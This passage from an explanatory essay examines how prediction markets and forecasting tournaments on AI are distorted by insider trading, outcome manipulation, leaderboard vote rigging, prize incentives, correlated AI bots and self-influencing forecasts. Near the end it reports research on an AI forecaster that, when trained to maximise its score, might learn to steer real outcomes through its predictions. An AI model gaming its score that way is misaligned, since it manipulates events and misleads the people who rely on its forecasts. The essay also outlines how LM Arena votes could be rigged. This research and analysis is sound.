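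The wording of AI contracts makes inside knowledge more valuable. According to *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, 87.5% of documented insider cases involve contracts on whether something will happen by a certain date, which is how people usually bet on model releases. Contracts with narrower windows pay winners more. In the collective's sample of markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen, a winning $1,000 bet earned an average of $9,000 if the contract named a single day, $3,000 if it covered up to a week, and $1,325 if it covered longer. Outsiders can reasonably estimate whether a model will appear this quarter, but without access to the schedule they are mostly guessing at the day.

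### What the rules forbid

Kalshi bans insider trading and checks its users' identity documents. In February 2026 it fined a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast $20,000 and suspended him for two years, after he had traded about $4,000 on markets about MrBeast's videos with nearly perfect success (Fortune, 2026). His employer then dismissed him. In March Kalshi also began to block politicians and athletes from certain markets in advance. It would be harder to block AI companies' employees this way, because there are thousands of them and they do not appear on any public list.

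Polymarket published stricter rules that month that forbid trading on stolen confidential information, trading on illegal tips, and betting by people who can influence the outcome. These rules cover both the engineer who knows the launch date and the one who can change it. They are hard to enforce because users of Polymarket's main site trade through wallets without verified identities, and a banned trader can open another wallet.

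At the end of March the head of enforcement at the CFTC, an American regulator, called it a myth that insider trading law doesn't cover prediction markets. In April the agency brought a case against a US soldier over bets on the fall of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

Employers have their own rules. OpenAI explicitly forbids staff to use its confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets. This protects ordinary traders but keeps the best-informed people out of the market. Readers lose little from this on a contract about next month's release, since the company will announce the date anyway. They could lose more on a contract about AGI by 2031, because staff at the leading companies have seen unreleased models and know how quickly their own research is moving. A company could make up for some of that loss by publishing the information itself.

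Congress is considering broader measures. The Public Integrity in Financial Prediction Markets Act would restrict federal officials and their staff, so it would not affect AI companies. The BETS OFF Act would ban bets on events that an individual could know about in advance or control, which seems to describe a model's release date fairly exactly. The collective suggests the milder remedy of offering fewer markets with very narrow windows.

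### Changing the event

The clearest evidence of outcome manipulation comes from Bitcoin. Since 12 February 2026, Polymarket has offered an "Up" contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price ends a five-minute window no lower than it started. A trader who holds the contract can buy Bitcoin just before the window closes to push the price to or above its starting level. Dai, Yu and Jia, of Stanford and Singapore Management University, looked for this kind of manipulation on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange.

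They found that net buying or selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50% after the contract began. The rise was 3.9 times as large when the contract was close to even, which is when pushing the price is most likely to decide the result. In those close windows, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas real news would have had a lasting effect.

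Dai and colleagues then picked out the 10% of windows with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600. A side that the market had given a 90% to 100% chance just before the close normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when a push went against it. In those cases, traders who had judged the odds correctly lost because somebody changed the outcome.

About 243,000 wallets traded, and 821 of them fitted the pattern of manipulators. These 821 made an estimated $8.2 million in the suspicious windows over two months and broke even in the rest, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. Dai and colleagues identified the wallets by their profits, so some may just have been lucky. One person may also own several of them. The reversals and the overturned favourites are stronger evidence, because they don't depend on who made money.

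Polymarket changed the rule in August, a few weeks after Bloomberg reported the study. The contract now settles on the average price over the last 60 seconds, so a ten-second push counts for only a sixth as much. The late trading largely disappeared. Using the same method, Dai and colleagues found 921 suspected wallets that had made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change. The same wallets made $8,000 in the next 79 days. Some of that fall was expected because a group chosen for its winnings tends to do worse afterwards, but pushes against the favourite were also no longer more likely to succeed than in ordinary windows.

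Traders can profit from pushing Bitcoin's price because the contract is worth more to them than the push costs. On AI markets, this depends on who can move the event. A company would be foolish to delay an important model to win a bet of a few thousand dollars, but one employee might do it, as in the example of the Friday launch, and so might a contractor or a supplier. A contract on whether a model will appear in a given quarter is safer than one on a given day, because a two-day delay rarely decides whether something happens in a quarter. Late trading in Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract rose by only about 7% for much the same reason.

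Contracts that depend on announcements are easier to influence. Kalshi's AGI contract depends on a company's own announcement, so an executive could settle it with a press release. Its price reflects both the chance that someone builds AGI and the chance that someone finds it useful to claim to have built it. OpenAI has already judged for itself that it met its target for an AI research intern.

### Changing the source

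Markets on which company has the best AI model need a ranking that everyone can check. Polymarket uses Chatbot Arena, now called LM Arena, where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site converts the votes into ratings. Kalshi's contracts on coding use test scores from LiveBench.

A ranking can badly misrepresent the product it is supposed to measure. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score that put one of them second on LM Arena. But Meta had entered an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that differed from the model people could download. LM Arena ranked the downloadable version around thirtieth. It said Meta had not done what the site expected of companies, and changed its policies.

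Meta's second place would not have won a bet on which company was leading, and Meta had obvious commercial reasons for wanting a high score. But a stronger company could also use a special version of its model to take first place. Bettors who had correctly judged which company made the best model would then lose, and employees who knew about the special version could have bet on it. Even without cheating, a well-calibrated price on such a contract forecasts only which company will top the leaderboard.

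*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) examines how outsiders can also change the table by voting. The models are anonymous during a vote, but an attacker can often recognise them by their answers. The simple method is to wait until the favoured model appears and vote for it. If that model had 1,500 wins and 1,500 losses against equally good opponents, another 44 wins would raise its rating by about 5 points, assuming the other ratings stayed the same. But with 190 models on the site, it would appear in only about 1% of contests, so the attacker would need to go through about 4,200 contests to cast those 44 votes.

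A faster method uses every contest. The site fits all the ratings together, so a vote for one model affects the others. If the favoured model has often played against model B, the attacker votes for B whenever it appears. As B's rating rises, the favoured model's past wins over B count for more, so its rating rises too. In simulations with about 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank. The simulations left out the live site's defences against automated voting, so a real attack would be harder.

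In mid-October 2026, a Polymarket bet on Anthropic to lead at the end of the month cost 23 cents. A trader who bought $10,000 worth and then got Anthropic to the top would have made a profit of about $33,500. Nobody is known to have rigged the votes to win such a bet. The attack is profitable only when the leading models are within a few points of each other, which is also when people most want to bet.

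LiveBench has no votes to rig, but test scores have other weaknesses. Sarma and colleagues report that the best models often score close to the maximum on leading benchmarks within two years, and that questions from many widely used benchmarks have leaked into training data. A model that has seen the questions gets a higher score without being more capable. Sarma and colleagues favour tests that add new questions every month or keep their questions secret.

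The Kalshi contracts also ignore later corrections, so a faulty score on the morning of 31 December would decide the bet even if LiveBench removed it that afternoon. The Bitcoin remedy would work here too. If the contract used the average score over the last 30 days, a false score on the final day would count for only a thirtieth of the result. But a company that released a much better model on 28 December would probably lose, although it deserved to win.

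When Polymarket traders dispute what a source says about an outcome, holders of the UMA token vote to settle it, and nothing in the arrangement prevents them from betting on the same question. In March 2025 traders accused one large holder of using about a quarter of the votes to settle a question about a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States as "yes", although no deal had been signed. Polymarket let the result stand. AI questions are prone to such disputes because terms such as "release" and "AGI" are vague. If a company opened a model to a few hundred testers just before a question's deadline, for example, token holders would have to decide whether that counted as a release.

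Metaculus has no token vote, and its forecasters have no money at stake. But when a question names a benchmark or a company announcement as the source for its answer, Metaculus's administrators have to rely on that source, even if the result comes from a model version that the company tuned for the test.

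## Do forecasting tournaments reward honest probabilities?

Forecasters on Metaculus cannot lose money on a question, but they can win prize money. The site's autumn contest, the Metaculus Cup, offers $5,000, and a tournament for AI systems offered $50,000 in the spring. Prizes encourage people to work on their forecasts, but they can also encourage them to publish numbers they do not believe. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, but a different number may give them a better chance of finishing first.

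### One prize and ten entrants

Suppose ten people enter a one-question contest, and all believe the event has a 70% chance of happening. The lowest Brier score wins the only prize, and the organisers break ties at random. The table shows how one entrant would fare with different reported probabilities.

| The other nine report | The entrant reports | Chance of winning | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
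| 70% | 70% | 10% | 0.21 |
| 70% | 100% | 70% | 0.30 |
| 100% | 100% | 10% | 0.30 |
| 100% | 70% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0% | 30% | 0.70 |

If the other nine entrants honestly report 70%, an entrant who does the same wins a tenth of the time. An entrant who reports 100% wins whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time, although their expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.30. Reporting 71% would win just as often against nine honest rivals, but a rival could then report 72%, and so on up to 100%.

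The entrants won't all report 100% either. If the other nine do, an entrant who also reports 100% ends up in a ten-way tie whatever happens, while one who reports less wins alone in the 30% of cases where the event doesn't happen.

The contest is stable when seven entrants report 100% and three report 0%. Each then has a 10% chance of winning, and nobody can improve their chance by switching. An honest report of 70% would never win, because one of the two groups is always closer to the outcome. The ten reports still average 70%, but the median, the figure Metaculus publishes, is 100%.

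*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) analyses forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival. Such forecasters should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 100%, which makes even well-calibrated people look overconfident. Someone who knows how they exaggerate can recover calibrated probabilities, but a journalist quoting a tournament forecast is unlikely to know how much each entrant wanted to win.

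In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes his explanation of how he did it. He modelled the games and his rivals' likely submissions, then looked for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize". *Grind or Gamble?* (Andersson, Holm and Wengström, 2016) reports a laboratory contest that did not involve forecasting, in which people could pay to raise their average performance or to make it more variable. They spent substantial amounts on variability when only the winner received a prize, and less when there were three levels of prize.

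Exaggeration can sometimes make the crowd's forecast more accurate. If ten forecasters have all read the same report and each also knows something private, averaging their honest forecasts gives the shared report too much weight. Contestants who exaggerate in the direction of their private information partly correct this. According to Witkowski and colleagues, *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (2013) finds that, in its model, averaging the exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than averaging honest ones. They add that modern methods of combining forecasts do better than a simple average and can use honest forecasts.

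### Do more questions remove the problem?

In the ten-entrant contest, one lucky guess decides the winner. With more questions, reckless forecasters should be less likely to win by luck. Metaculus made this argument in response to Sempere's 2020 criticism of tournament prizes in *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*. It thought that with more than about 20 questions, the chance of winning through extreme forecasts would probably be vanishingly small.

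Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, used simulated tournaments to estimate how much distorting forecasts improves a forecaster's chance of a top-three finish. In one simulation, an ideal forecaster who knew the true spread of possible answers to each question competed with 30 others on five questions. With honest forecasts, the ideal forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, not far above the 9.7% expected from luck. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. Distorting a single forecast helped much less once a tournament had more than about ten questions.

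Another of their simulations is less reassuring. With 100 entrants and 30 questions, the ideal forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time, while forecasters whose estimates were somewhat off-centre did so about 15% of the time. All 30 questions had the same kind of very uncertain answer, which gives luck a large role. But the simulation also had more questions than the 20 that Metaculus thought would be enough.

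In theory, a large number of questions can create the opposite distortion. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) considers an expert who knows that each of many events has a 90% chance, while every rival reports 50%. An honest expert beats these rivals only if more than 70% of the events happen. An expert who reports 70% each time wins if more than 60% happen, which gives better protection against bad luck. But the reader gets a less accurate forecast, with an expected Brier score of 0.13 instead of 0.09.

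However, the expert gains almost nothing by hedging, because with 32 questions honest forecasts would already win more than 99.9% of the time. Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants will give roughly honest forecasts if they are unsure enough about how good the other is and how the events will turn out. They expect this to hold for tournaments with a moderate number of questions, such as those on geopolitics.

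These results suggest that forecasters in long tournaments do not distort their forecasts much, but none of them measures what real forecasters do. A researcher could measure this by randomly assigning entrants either to be paid in proportion to their score or to compete for a first-place prize, then comparing how extreme the two groups' forecasts are.

### Prizes by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues propose removing the incentive to exaggerate by awarding the prize through a lottery. In a contest with n entrants, each starts with a 1/n chance of winning, and the organisers then adjust it:

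chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

Scores run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so one minus the Brier score can be used. Suppose nine of the ten entrants report 70%. If the tenth also believes 70%, reporting it gives a 10% chance of winning. Exaggerating to 100% lowers the expected score by 0.09 and the chance of winning to 9.1%. Honesty is the best strategy because the chance of winning now rises and falls with the expected score.

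The lottery is bad at finding the best forecaster. Someone who predicts the outcome perfectly against nine rivals who always say 50% wins only 12.5% of the time. The remedy is to hold a separate lottery for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, the best forecaster almost certainly wins. Forecasters still do best by reporting honestly, as long as learning the answer to one question would not change their views on the others. AI questions often don't meet this condition, because a surprising jump in one benchmark changes what people expect of the rest.

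This version also needs far more questions. According to *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), increasing the number of entrants from 10 to 100 multiplies the number of questions needed by about 20, compared with about 2 for an ordinary contest with honest entrants. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) proposes adding noise to the choice of winner. The noisy contest needs about as few questions as an ordinary one, but guarantees only that reports will be close to what forecasters believe.

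Srinivasan and colleagues know of no meaningful competition that has used either method, and they think organisers dislike picking winners at random. Yet Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest needs some randomness to always make honesty strictly the best strategy. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore try to reduce the role of luck by scoring forecasters against the combined forecast of the most accurate entrants instead of the outcome. A forecaster who gave 6% to an event with a true chance of 5% would no longer lose heavily if the event happened. Srinivasan and colleagues have not proved that this makes honesty the best strategy.

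### Other ways to gain a higher score

Sempere and Lawsen list other problems besides prizes for the top few. They show that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting platform, was not proper in 2021. The site averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open, so if a question ended early, the average covered only the days before it ended.

Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks from now, and otherwise the question runs for a year and resolves "no". If the event happens, the first two weeks decide the entire score. If it doesn't, they count for only 2/52 of it. The best forecast for those two weeks is therefore

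0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) = 74%.

A forecaster who reports 74% and then drops to zero has an expected score of 0.026, where lower is better, compared with 0.081 for one who starts with an honest 10%. Many AI questions would reward this strategy, since an announcement of AGI could resolve them as "yes" at any time, but they can resolve as "no" only at the deadline. Metaculus prevents this by assigning scores of zero for the time after an early resolution.

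Good Judgment, the company behind the platform, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw. It had reported it during an earlier tournament run by a US intelligence agency, but the other participants voted not to correct it. The company's professional superforecasters used a separate site with a proper scoring rule. On the open platform, a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office started with suspiciously high probabilities. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that forecasters inflated them deliberately. People may have learned from their past results that high early forecasts scored well.

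Forecasters can also improve their average Brier score by choosing easy questions. Someone with an average of 0.09 should expect it to worsen if they answer a question with a true chance between 10% and 90%, even if they know that chance exactly. This gives them a reason to skip uncertain questions, which are the ones officials most need help with.

Rules that add up scores over many questions have the opposite problem, because they reward copying. If three people forecast 50%, 70% and 90% for an event with a 70% chance, their expected Brier scores average 0.237. Someone who copies the group's average gets a better expected score, 0.21, without knowing anything about the subject. Either Lawsen or Sempere, one of whom was among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, thought that copying the site's median could take a new user into the top 100 within a few months. Copying also makes the crowd's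 forecast slower to respond to news, because people who copy rarely update.

Finally, prizes discourage forecasters from sharing what they know. The best evidence comes from a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize. After a first round with few comments, the organisers required each participant to post at least three. Sempere and Lawsen heard from a top-ten forecaster who had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with money at stake. Five of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus had commented on 6% or fewer of the questions they forecast, although one had commented on 60%. These figures do not measure how much information the prizes suppressed, because there was no comparison group without prizes.

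### How Metaculus divides its prizes

Metaculus has fixed some of these problems since 2021. It now ranks tournament entrants by the sum of their Peer scores. A Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100, so a positive score means the forecaster did better than the others. A skipped question counts as zero, which removes the reward for avoiding hard questions. Questions that everyone finds easy add nothing to anyone's total.

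Metaculus gives each entrant a share of the prize money proportional to the square of their total score, and entrants with negative totals get nothing. Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* gives an example in which totals of 1,200, 600 and 300 points earn $762, $190 and $48 from a $1,000 pool. Before March 2024, a single forecaster had sometimes taken more than 90% of the pool. Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring* reports that when Metaculus applied the new formula to past tournaments, the winner's average share fell from 41% to 21% and the top ten's combined share rose from 61% to 73%.

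Metaculus considered making prizes proportional to total scores, which would have given forecasters less reason to gamble. It rejected the idea because everyone would have received a small amount, and it wanted to reward the best forecasters more. Squaring the total scores rewards luck as well as skill, since a lucky high total gains more money than an unlucky low one loses.

Metaculus describes its formula as "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. A rough calculation supports this for leading forecasters but not for everybody. Suppose an entrant has 600 points from other questions, and everyone, including the entrant, thinks the event in one more question is 70% likely. An honest forecast leaves the entrant's squared total at 360,000. A forecast of 99% gains 35 points if the event happens and loses 340 if it doesn't, so the expected squared total falls to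 about 302,000.

For an entrant with only 50 points, the same gamble doubles the expected squared total, from 2,500 to about 5,000, because a negative total isn't penalized. In this example, the gamble stops raising the expected squared total at around 180 points. The median Peer score on yes-or-no questions was +2 in late 2023, so an entrant who scored that on each of the fifty or so questions in a Metaculus Cup would finish with about 100 points. Metaculus also no longer pays prizes below $50, which gives people near that threshold another reason to gamble. The calculation shows an incentive to gamble, but nobody has checked whether ordinary entrants act on it.

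To discourage copying, Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast at the start of many tournament questions and sometimes gives this period extra weight. In the current Cup, the prize pool grows by $2,500 if the community's combined forecast beats that of a guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras. This gives entrants a small shared reason to help each other, although they still compete for shares of the money.

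### Questions about the 2030s

Forecasters have much stronger incentives in a three-month tournament than on a question about when AGI will arrive. A score that comes in ten years does little to motivate anyone today, even under a proper scoring rule.

One forecaster on CSET-Foretell, another forecasting platform, admitted this about a question on whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook under antitrust law. A lawsuit could resolve the question as "yes" at any time, but a "no" would take about five years. The forecaster, who was in the site's top 1%, wrote, "If this question resolves positively I will get a lot of points." They did not expect to still care about their score by the time the question could resolve as "no".

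This impatience has the same effect as the flawed rule on Good Judgment Open. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 20% chance, and cares a fraction w as much about the later score for a "no" as about the earlier score for a "yes". They do best by forecasting 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8w). That is 20% if they care about both scores equally, 33% if the later score matters half as much, and 71% if it matters a tenth as much. Impatience should therefore raise forecasts that AGI will arrive before a given date, though this is an inference from the arithmetic and no study has measured the effect on AI timelines.

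Metaculus sometimes sets prize money aside for distant questions, as when it reserved $10,000 of a biosecurity tournament's prizes for questions about 2032. In 2024, that money was worth about $6,800 to someone who discounted future money at 5% a year, so forecasters still had a reason to compete for it. But they can collect it only by waiting until those questions resolve, and most would have to wait longer for questions about AGI.

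Reputation may matter more than the eventual score. Sempere and Lawsen note that forecasters can choose which of their results to publicise. A commentator who gives an unusually early date for AGI becomes famous if the date proves right and can point to other predictions if it doesn't. An analyst at a bank has a reason to stay close to Metaculus's date, because being wrong along with everyone else is easier to explain. The first incentive widens the spread of published dates and the second narrows it, but nobody has measured either effect on AI forecasts.

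Forecasters may also use agreement with the crowd in place of a score. Someone who has just joined Metaculus can see the current AGI estimate but will not learn for years whether a different answer would have been better. If many of the roughly 1,900 forecasters on that question started from the published median and adjusted it slightly, the question has far fewer than 1,900 independent opinions. This happens to careful forecasters too. In 2024, Lifland shifted towards the views of people around him, though he may also have learned something from them.

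### When the entrants are AI systems

AI systems have become good enough to compete for these prizes. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI system on the test, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. On questions taken from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustments that become less reliable over time.

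Metaculus compared AI and human forecasters on the same new questions. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 AI bots answered 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus combined the ten best bots into a team, which scored 1.25 points below the professionals per question, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. In the 2026 tournament, nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

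The gap was even smaller in the summer, at 0.26 points, and only four of the ten professionals beat every bot, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), reported on 1 December. Humans and bots also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, where bots held five of the top ten places in late August, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes such bots.

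Good bots make forecasts cheap. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast on whether the common cold would become half as common by 2040. It took five minutes, while a team of human superforecasters could cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. The $8 forecast was 7%, Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%.

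Cheap bots can shrink the prizes that human forecasters win. Suppose ten equally good humans split a $5,000 pool, getting $500 each, while everyone else has a negative score. If forty equally good bots join, each of the fifty gets $100. Some of the humans would probably stop, perhaps including people who know things the bots don't. The bots' owners could also find the prizes disappointing. At $8 a forecast, answering all 297 questions in the spring tournament would cost about $2,400, while the $50,000 pool averaged $450 for each of the 111 bots that Metaculus did not run itself. Both outcomes are inferences, and no one has tracked how many human forecasters leave when bots arrive.

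By one account, a similar squeeze has begun in prediction markets. A founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He did not expect to repeat this, because his AI had already made the easy profits and others with similar AIs had begun to compete for the rest.

Bots with similar forecasts also bring back the incentives of the ten-entrant contest. Forty bots built on the same model may reach almost the same probability, so the owner of one can stand out only by distorting its forecast. Someone with several bots could gamble by distorting each one's forecasts differently. Under Metaculus's formula, two bots with totals of +300 and −100 together earn a squared total of 90,000, while two that each score +100 earn 20,000. Preseen had two bots in the spring top ten, but both did well, and nothing suggests it was gambling this way.

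Similar bots matter for the published forecast as well as for the prizes. Averaging many forecasts works because individual errors cancel out, but errors that everyone shares remain. If each of n forecasters has a typical error of s, and every pair's errors have a correlation of c, the average has a typical error of

s × √(c + (1 − c)/n).

The table applies this formula to some invented crowds.

| Crowd | Typical individual error | Correlation between errors | Typical error of the average |
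|---|---|---|---|
| 2 independent forecasters | 10 points | 0 | 7.1 points |
| 100 independent forecasters | 10 points | 0 | 1 point |
| 100 similar bots | 10 points | 0.8 | 9 points |
| 100 independent people without AI help | 20 points | 0 | 2 points |
| The same 100 people consulting one AI | 10 points | 0.5 | 7.1 points |

The hundred similar bots do worse than two independent forecasters. In the last two rows, AI help halves each person's error but more than triples the crowd's.

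There is evidence that bots make correlated errors. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) tested models on yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament and found that the strongest standard models gave tightly correlated forecasts, while Grok 4 and a model trained specially for forecasting differed more from the rest. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review, reports that adding a weaker model with different errors can improve a combined forecast more than adding a stronger one that makes the same errors as the others. One bot maker in the spring tournament included Grok for this reason and finished 11th.

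Metaculus's results fit this. In the summer, all 274 bots combined scored 12.08 points below the professionals, far worse than the team of ten. But the extra bots were weaker as well as similar, and Metaculus did not separate the two effects. Choosing bots for both accuracy and variety would probably work better than adding more of them.

Less is known about crowds of people who consult AI. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) warns that many forecasters may privately ask the same authoritative source, which would make their errors more alike even if none of them copied each other. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* cites a preregistered study in which AI help improved people's forecasts, even when the researchers had told the AI to be overconfident. That is a gain in individual accuracy, like the one in the table's invented crowd. Whether the combined forecast gets better or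 worse depends on how correlated the errors become. Metaculus could estimate this by hiding AI forecasts from a random half of its users.

AI forecasters' good record may not be much evidence that they are accurate on distant AI questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how quickly their skill declines on other kinds. In July, Alexander had asked two of them about a US-China treaty to slow AI, with checks on data centres. They gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance, and he doubted that such questions were within their expertise. He also supports the treaty, and admitted that it looked bad to reject the bots the first time their forecasts went against his view. Bots that search the web before answering will probably find Metaculus's AGI estimate and *AI 2027*, so their agreement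 with those forecasts would be weak evidence that the dates are right.

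## Can forecasts stay accurate while people act on them?

Forecasters competing for prizes are tempted to exaggerate because they have to beat their rivals. A forecaster whose published number changes events is also tempted to publish a false number that makes the event easier to predict, even without rivals and under a proper scoring rule.

### The temptation to steer

Suppose an analyst publishes the probability p that an AI company will reach a milestone within two years. Investors and engineers respond to the forecast, so the true chance becomes 0.2 + 0.6p. The forecast is accurate only if p is 50%, because the true chance is then also 50%.

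| Published forecast | True chance after publication | Error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20 points | 0.20 |
| 30% | 38% | 8 points | 0.242 |
| 50% | 50% | None | 0.25 |
| 80% | 68% | 12 points | 0.232 |
| 100% | 80% | 20 points | 0.20 |

The honest forecast scores worse than every other possible forecast, including those not in the table. Announcing 100% brings in money and talent, which makes success likely and therefore easy to predict. Announcing 0% drives them away, which makes failure equally easy to predict. The 20-point error worsens the analyst's Brier score, but the reduced uncertainty improves it by more.

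Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty for false certainty is so severe that the analyst would not forecast 100%. But the analyst would still score best by forecasting about 83%, which would make the true chance about 70%.

The error is smaller when the forecast has less influence on the outcome. Under the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast usually misses the true chance by its distance from 50% times the amount the true chance moves per point of forecast. Suppose raising the forecast by ten points raises the true chance by one point, and the honest forecast, the one that would match the true chance once published, is 80%. The analyst then does best by publishing about 84%, which is about 3.4 points above the resulting true chance.

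A single user of a forecasting platform has almost no reason to steer the outcome. If their forecast makes up 1% of the published average, the slope of 0.6 shrinks to 0.006, and the error worth making is at most 0.3 points. Oesterheld and colleagues reach a similar result for prediction markets, where the price ends up near a fixed point if every trader is small. The incentive to steer is strongest for a single prominent forecaster or for a few traders who dominate a market.

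### Audits and fines

Chan proposes auditing forecasters and fining those who publish numbers they do not believe. In Chan's model, an audit is more likely to catch a forecaster whose number is further from the truth.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and publishing a forecast moves the true chance 60% of the way from there towards the forecast. Without audits, a forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by announcing 100%. Suppose instead that audits catch the forecaster with a probability equal to the squared gap between the forecast and 70%. If the fine equals the worst possible Brier score, the best forecast to announce falls to 85%, and if the fine is five times as large, it falls to 72.5%. Chan proves that under a proper scoring rule, no fine makes exact honesty the best strategy unless the underlying chance is 0, 50% or 100%.

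Chan therefore replaces the proper scoring rule with a fixed fee, minus any fine. This removes forecasters' reward for steering the outcome, but it removes their reward for research too. The scheme also requires the auditor to know what the right number was. Chan acknowledges that a wrong forecast can look as plausible as a right one, and that it is unclear how anyone would fine an algorithm.

Chan's standard of honesty is also a problem, because it treats any forecast other than the underlying chance as manipulation, even when publishing that chance makes it wrong. In one of the models, a candidate who looks certain to win loses votes because supporters stay at home. A forecaster who publishes the candidate's underlying 90% chance passes the audit, but the candidate's true chance then drops to about 64%.

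For AI timelines, an auditor could more easily check whether a published date matches the forecaster's private notes and models. This would catch a campaigner who expected 2035 but published 2028, though not a forecaster who was honestly mistaken. Since survey respondents and scenario writers usually face no scoring rule, such an audit might be the only check on them.

### Scoring rules that reward near-honesty

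Oesterheld and colleagues found a scoring rule that works without an auditor for yes-or-no questions, provided the organiser knows an upper limit on how much the forecast can influence the event. Under this rule, the organiser can make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as they want.

The rule works by making the stakes rise exponentially with the probability, which makes it impractical. With the earlier slope of 0.6, keeping the error below 5 points requires the penalty for a small misreport to be about 7 times as large near 67% as near 50%. Keeping the error below 1 point requires it to be about 22,000 times as large. A forecaster would work hard on a question near 67% and put little effort into one near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has similarly lopsided stakes.

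When several forecasts would be honest, the rule also gives forecasters a reason to prefer one of them. In their example, a newspaper forecasts the chance of a bank run, and 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published. If the stakes rise with the probability of a run, the newspaper scores best with 90%, so it has a reason to cause a run. The organiser can reverse the rule so that 10% scores best, but only if they know in advance which outcome is better.

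No proper scoring rule can give the same guarantee for questions with three or more outcomes. The error the organiser must accept grows at least in proportion to the forecaster's influence. This matters for forecasts of when AGI will arrive, which have many possible outcomes. Splitting the forecast into two yes-or-no questions, such as "before 2030" and "before 2035", does not help if the same person answers both, because the two scores add up to one score for a three-way forecast.

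To see how large the errors could be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes. The average error was equivalent to putting one outcome about 7 points too high and another 7 points too low. The simulations show when steering would improve a forecaster's score, but not how often real forecasters do it. To steer, a human forecaster would need to know how readers will react and care more about the score than about being right.

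Oesterheld and colleagues were mainly concerned that an AI system trained to maximise its score might learn to steer outcomes through its forecasts without anybody intending it. They suggest a training method that treats the true probability as fixed at each step and moves the forecast towards it. Under suitable conditions, this leads to a fixed point, where the forecast stays accurate after people respond to it, and the system does not choose which fixed point it reaches.

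### One forecast for each action

Organisers can also change the question so it no longer depends on how people react. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) recommends conditional forecasts, which give a separate probability for each action people might take.

In the earlier example, officials act only if the published risk of a blackout reaches 50%. No single forecast is correct, but the pair "70% if officials do nothing, 10% if they act" is correct whatever they decide. Climate scientists also project temperatures separately for several emissions scenarios.

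Sarma and colleagues want AI forecasts to be conditional on decisions, for example by estimating how timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. They expect senior officials will have to insist on it, because planners rarely build forecasts into their plans unprompted.

Making a forecast conditional on an action removes the feedback only if the forecast affects the outcome through that action alone. A forecast of AGI by 2030 "if governments do not pause AI" may still attract investors, who speed up AI. The forecaster could add conditions about investment, but two policies and three levels of investment already require six forecasts.

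Scoring is also harder, because people take only one of the possible actions. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm, which can be retold with two AI safety projects. Project A has a 50% chance of success and project B has 25%. A ministry will fund whichever project the forecaster rates higher. If the forecaster is honest, the ministry funds A and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). If the forecaster falsely puts A at 20% and honestly puts B at 25%, the ministry funds B and the expected score improves to 0.19. The false forecast halves the ministry's chance of success, and nobody can check it because A is never funded.

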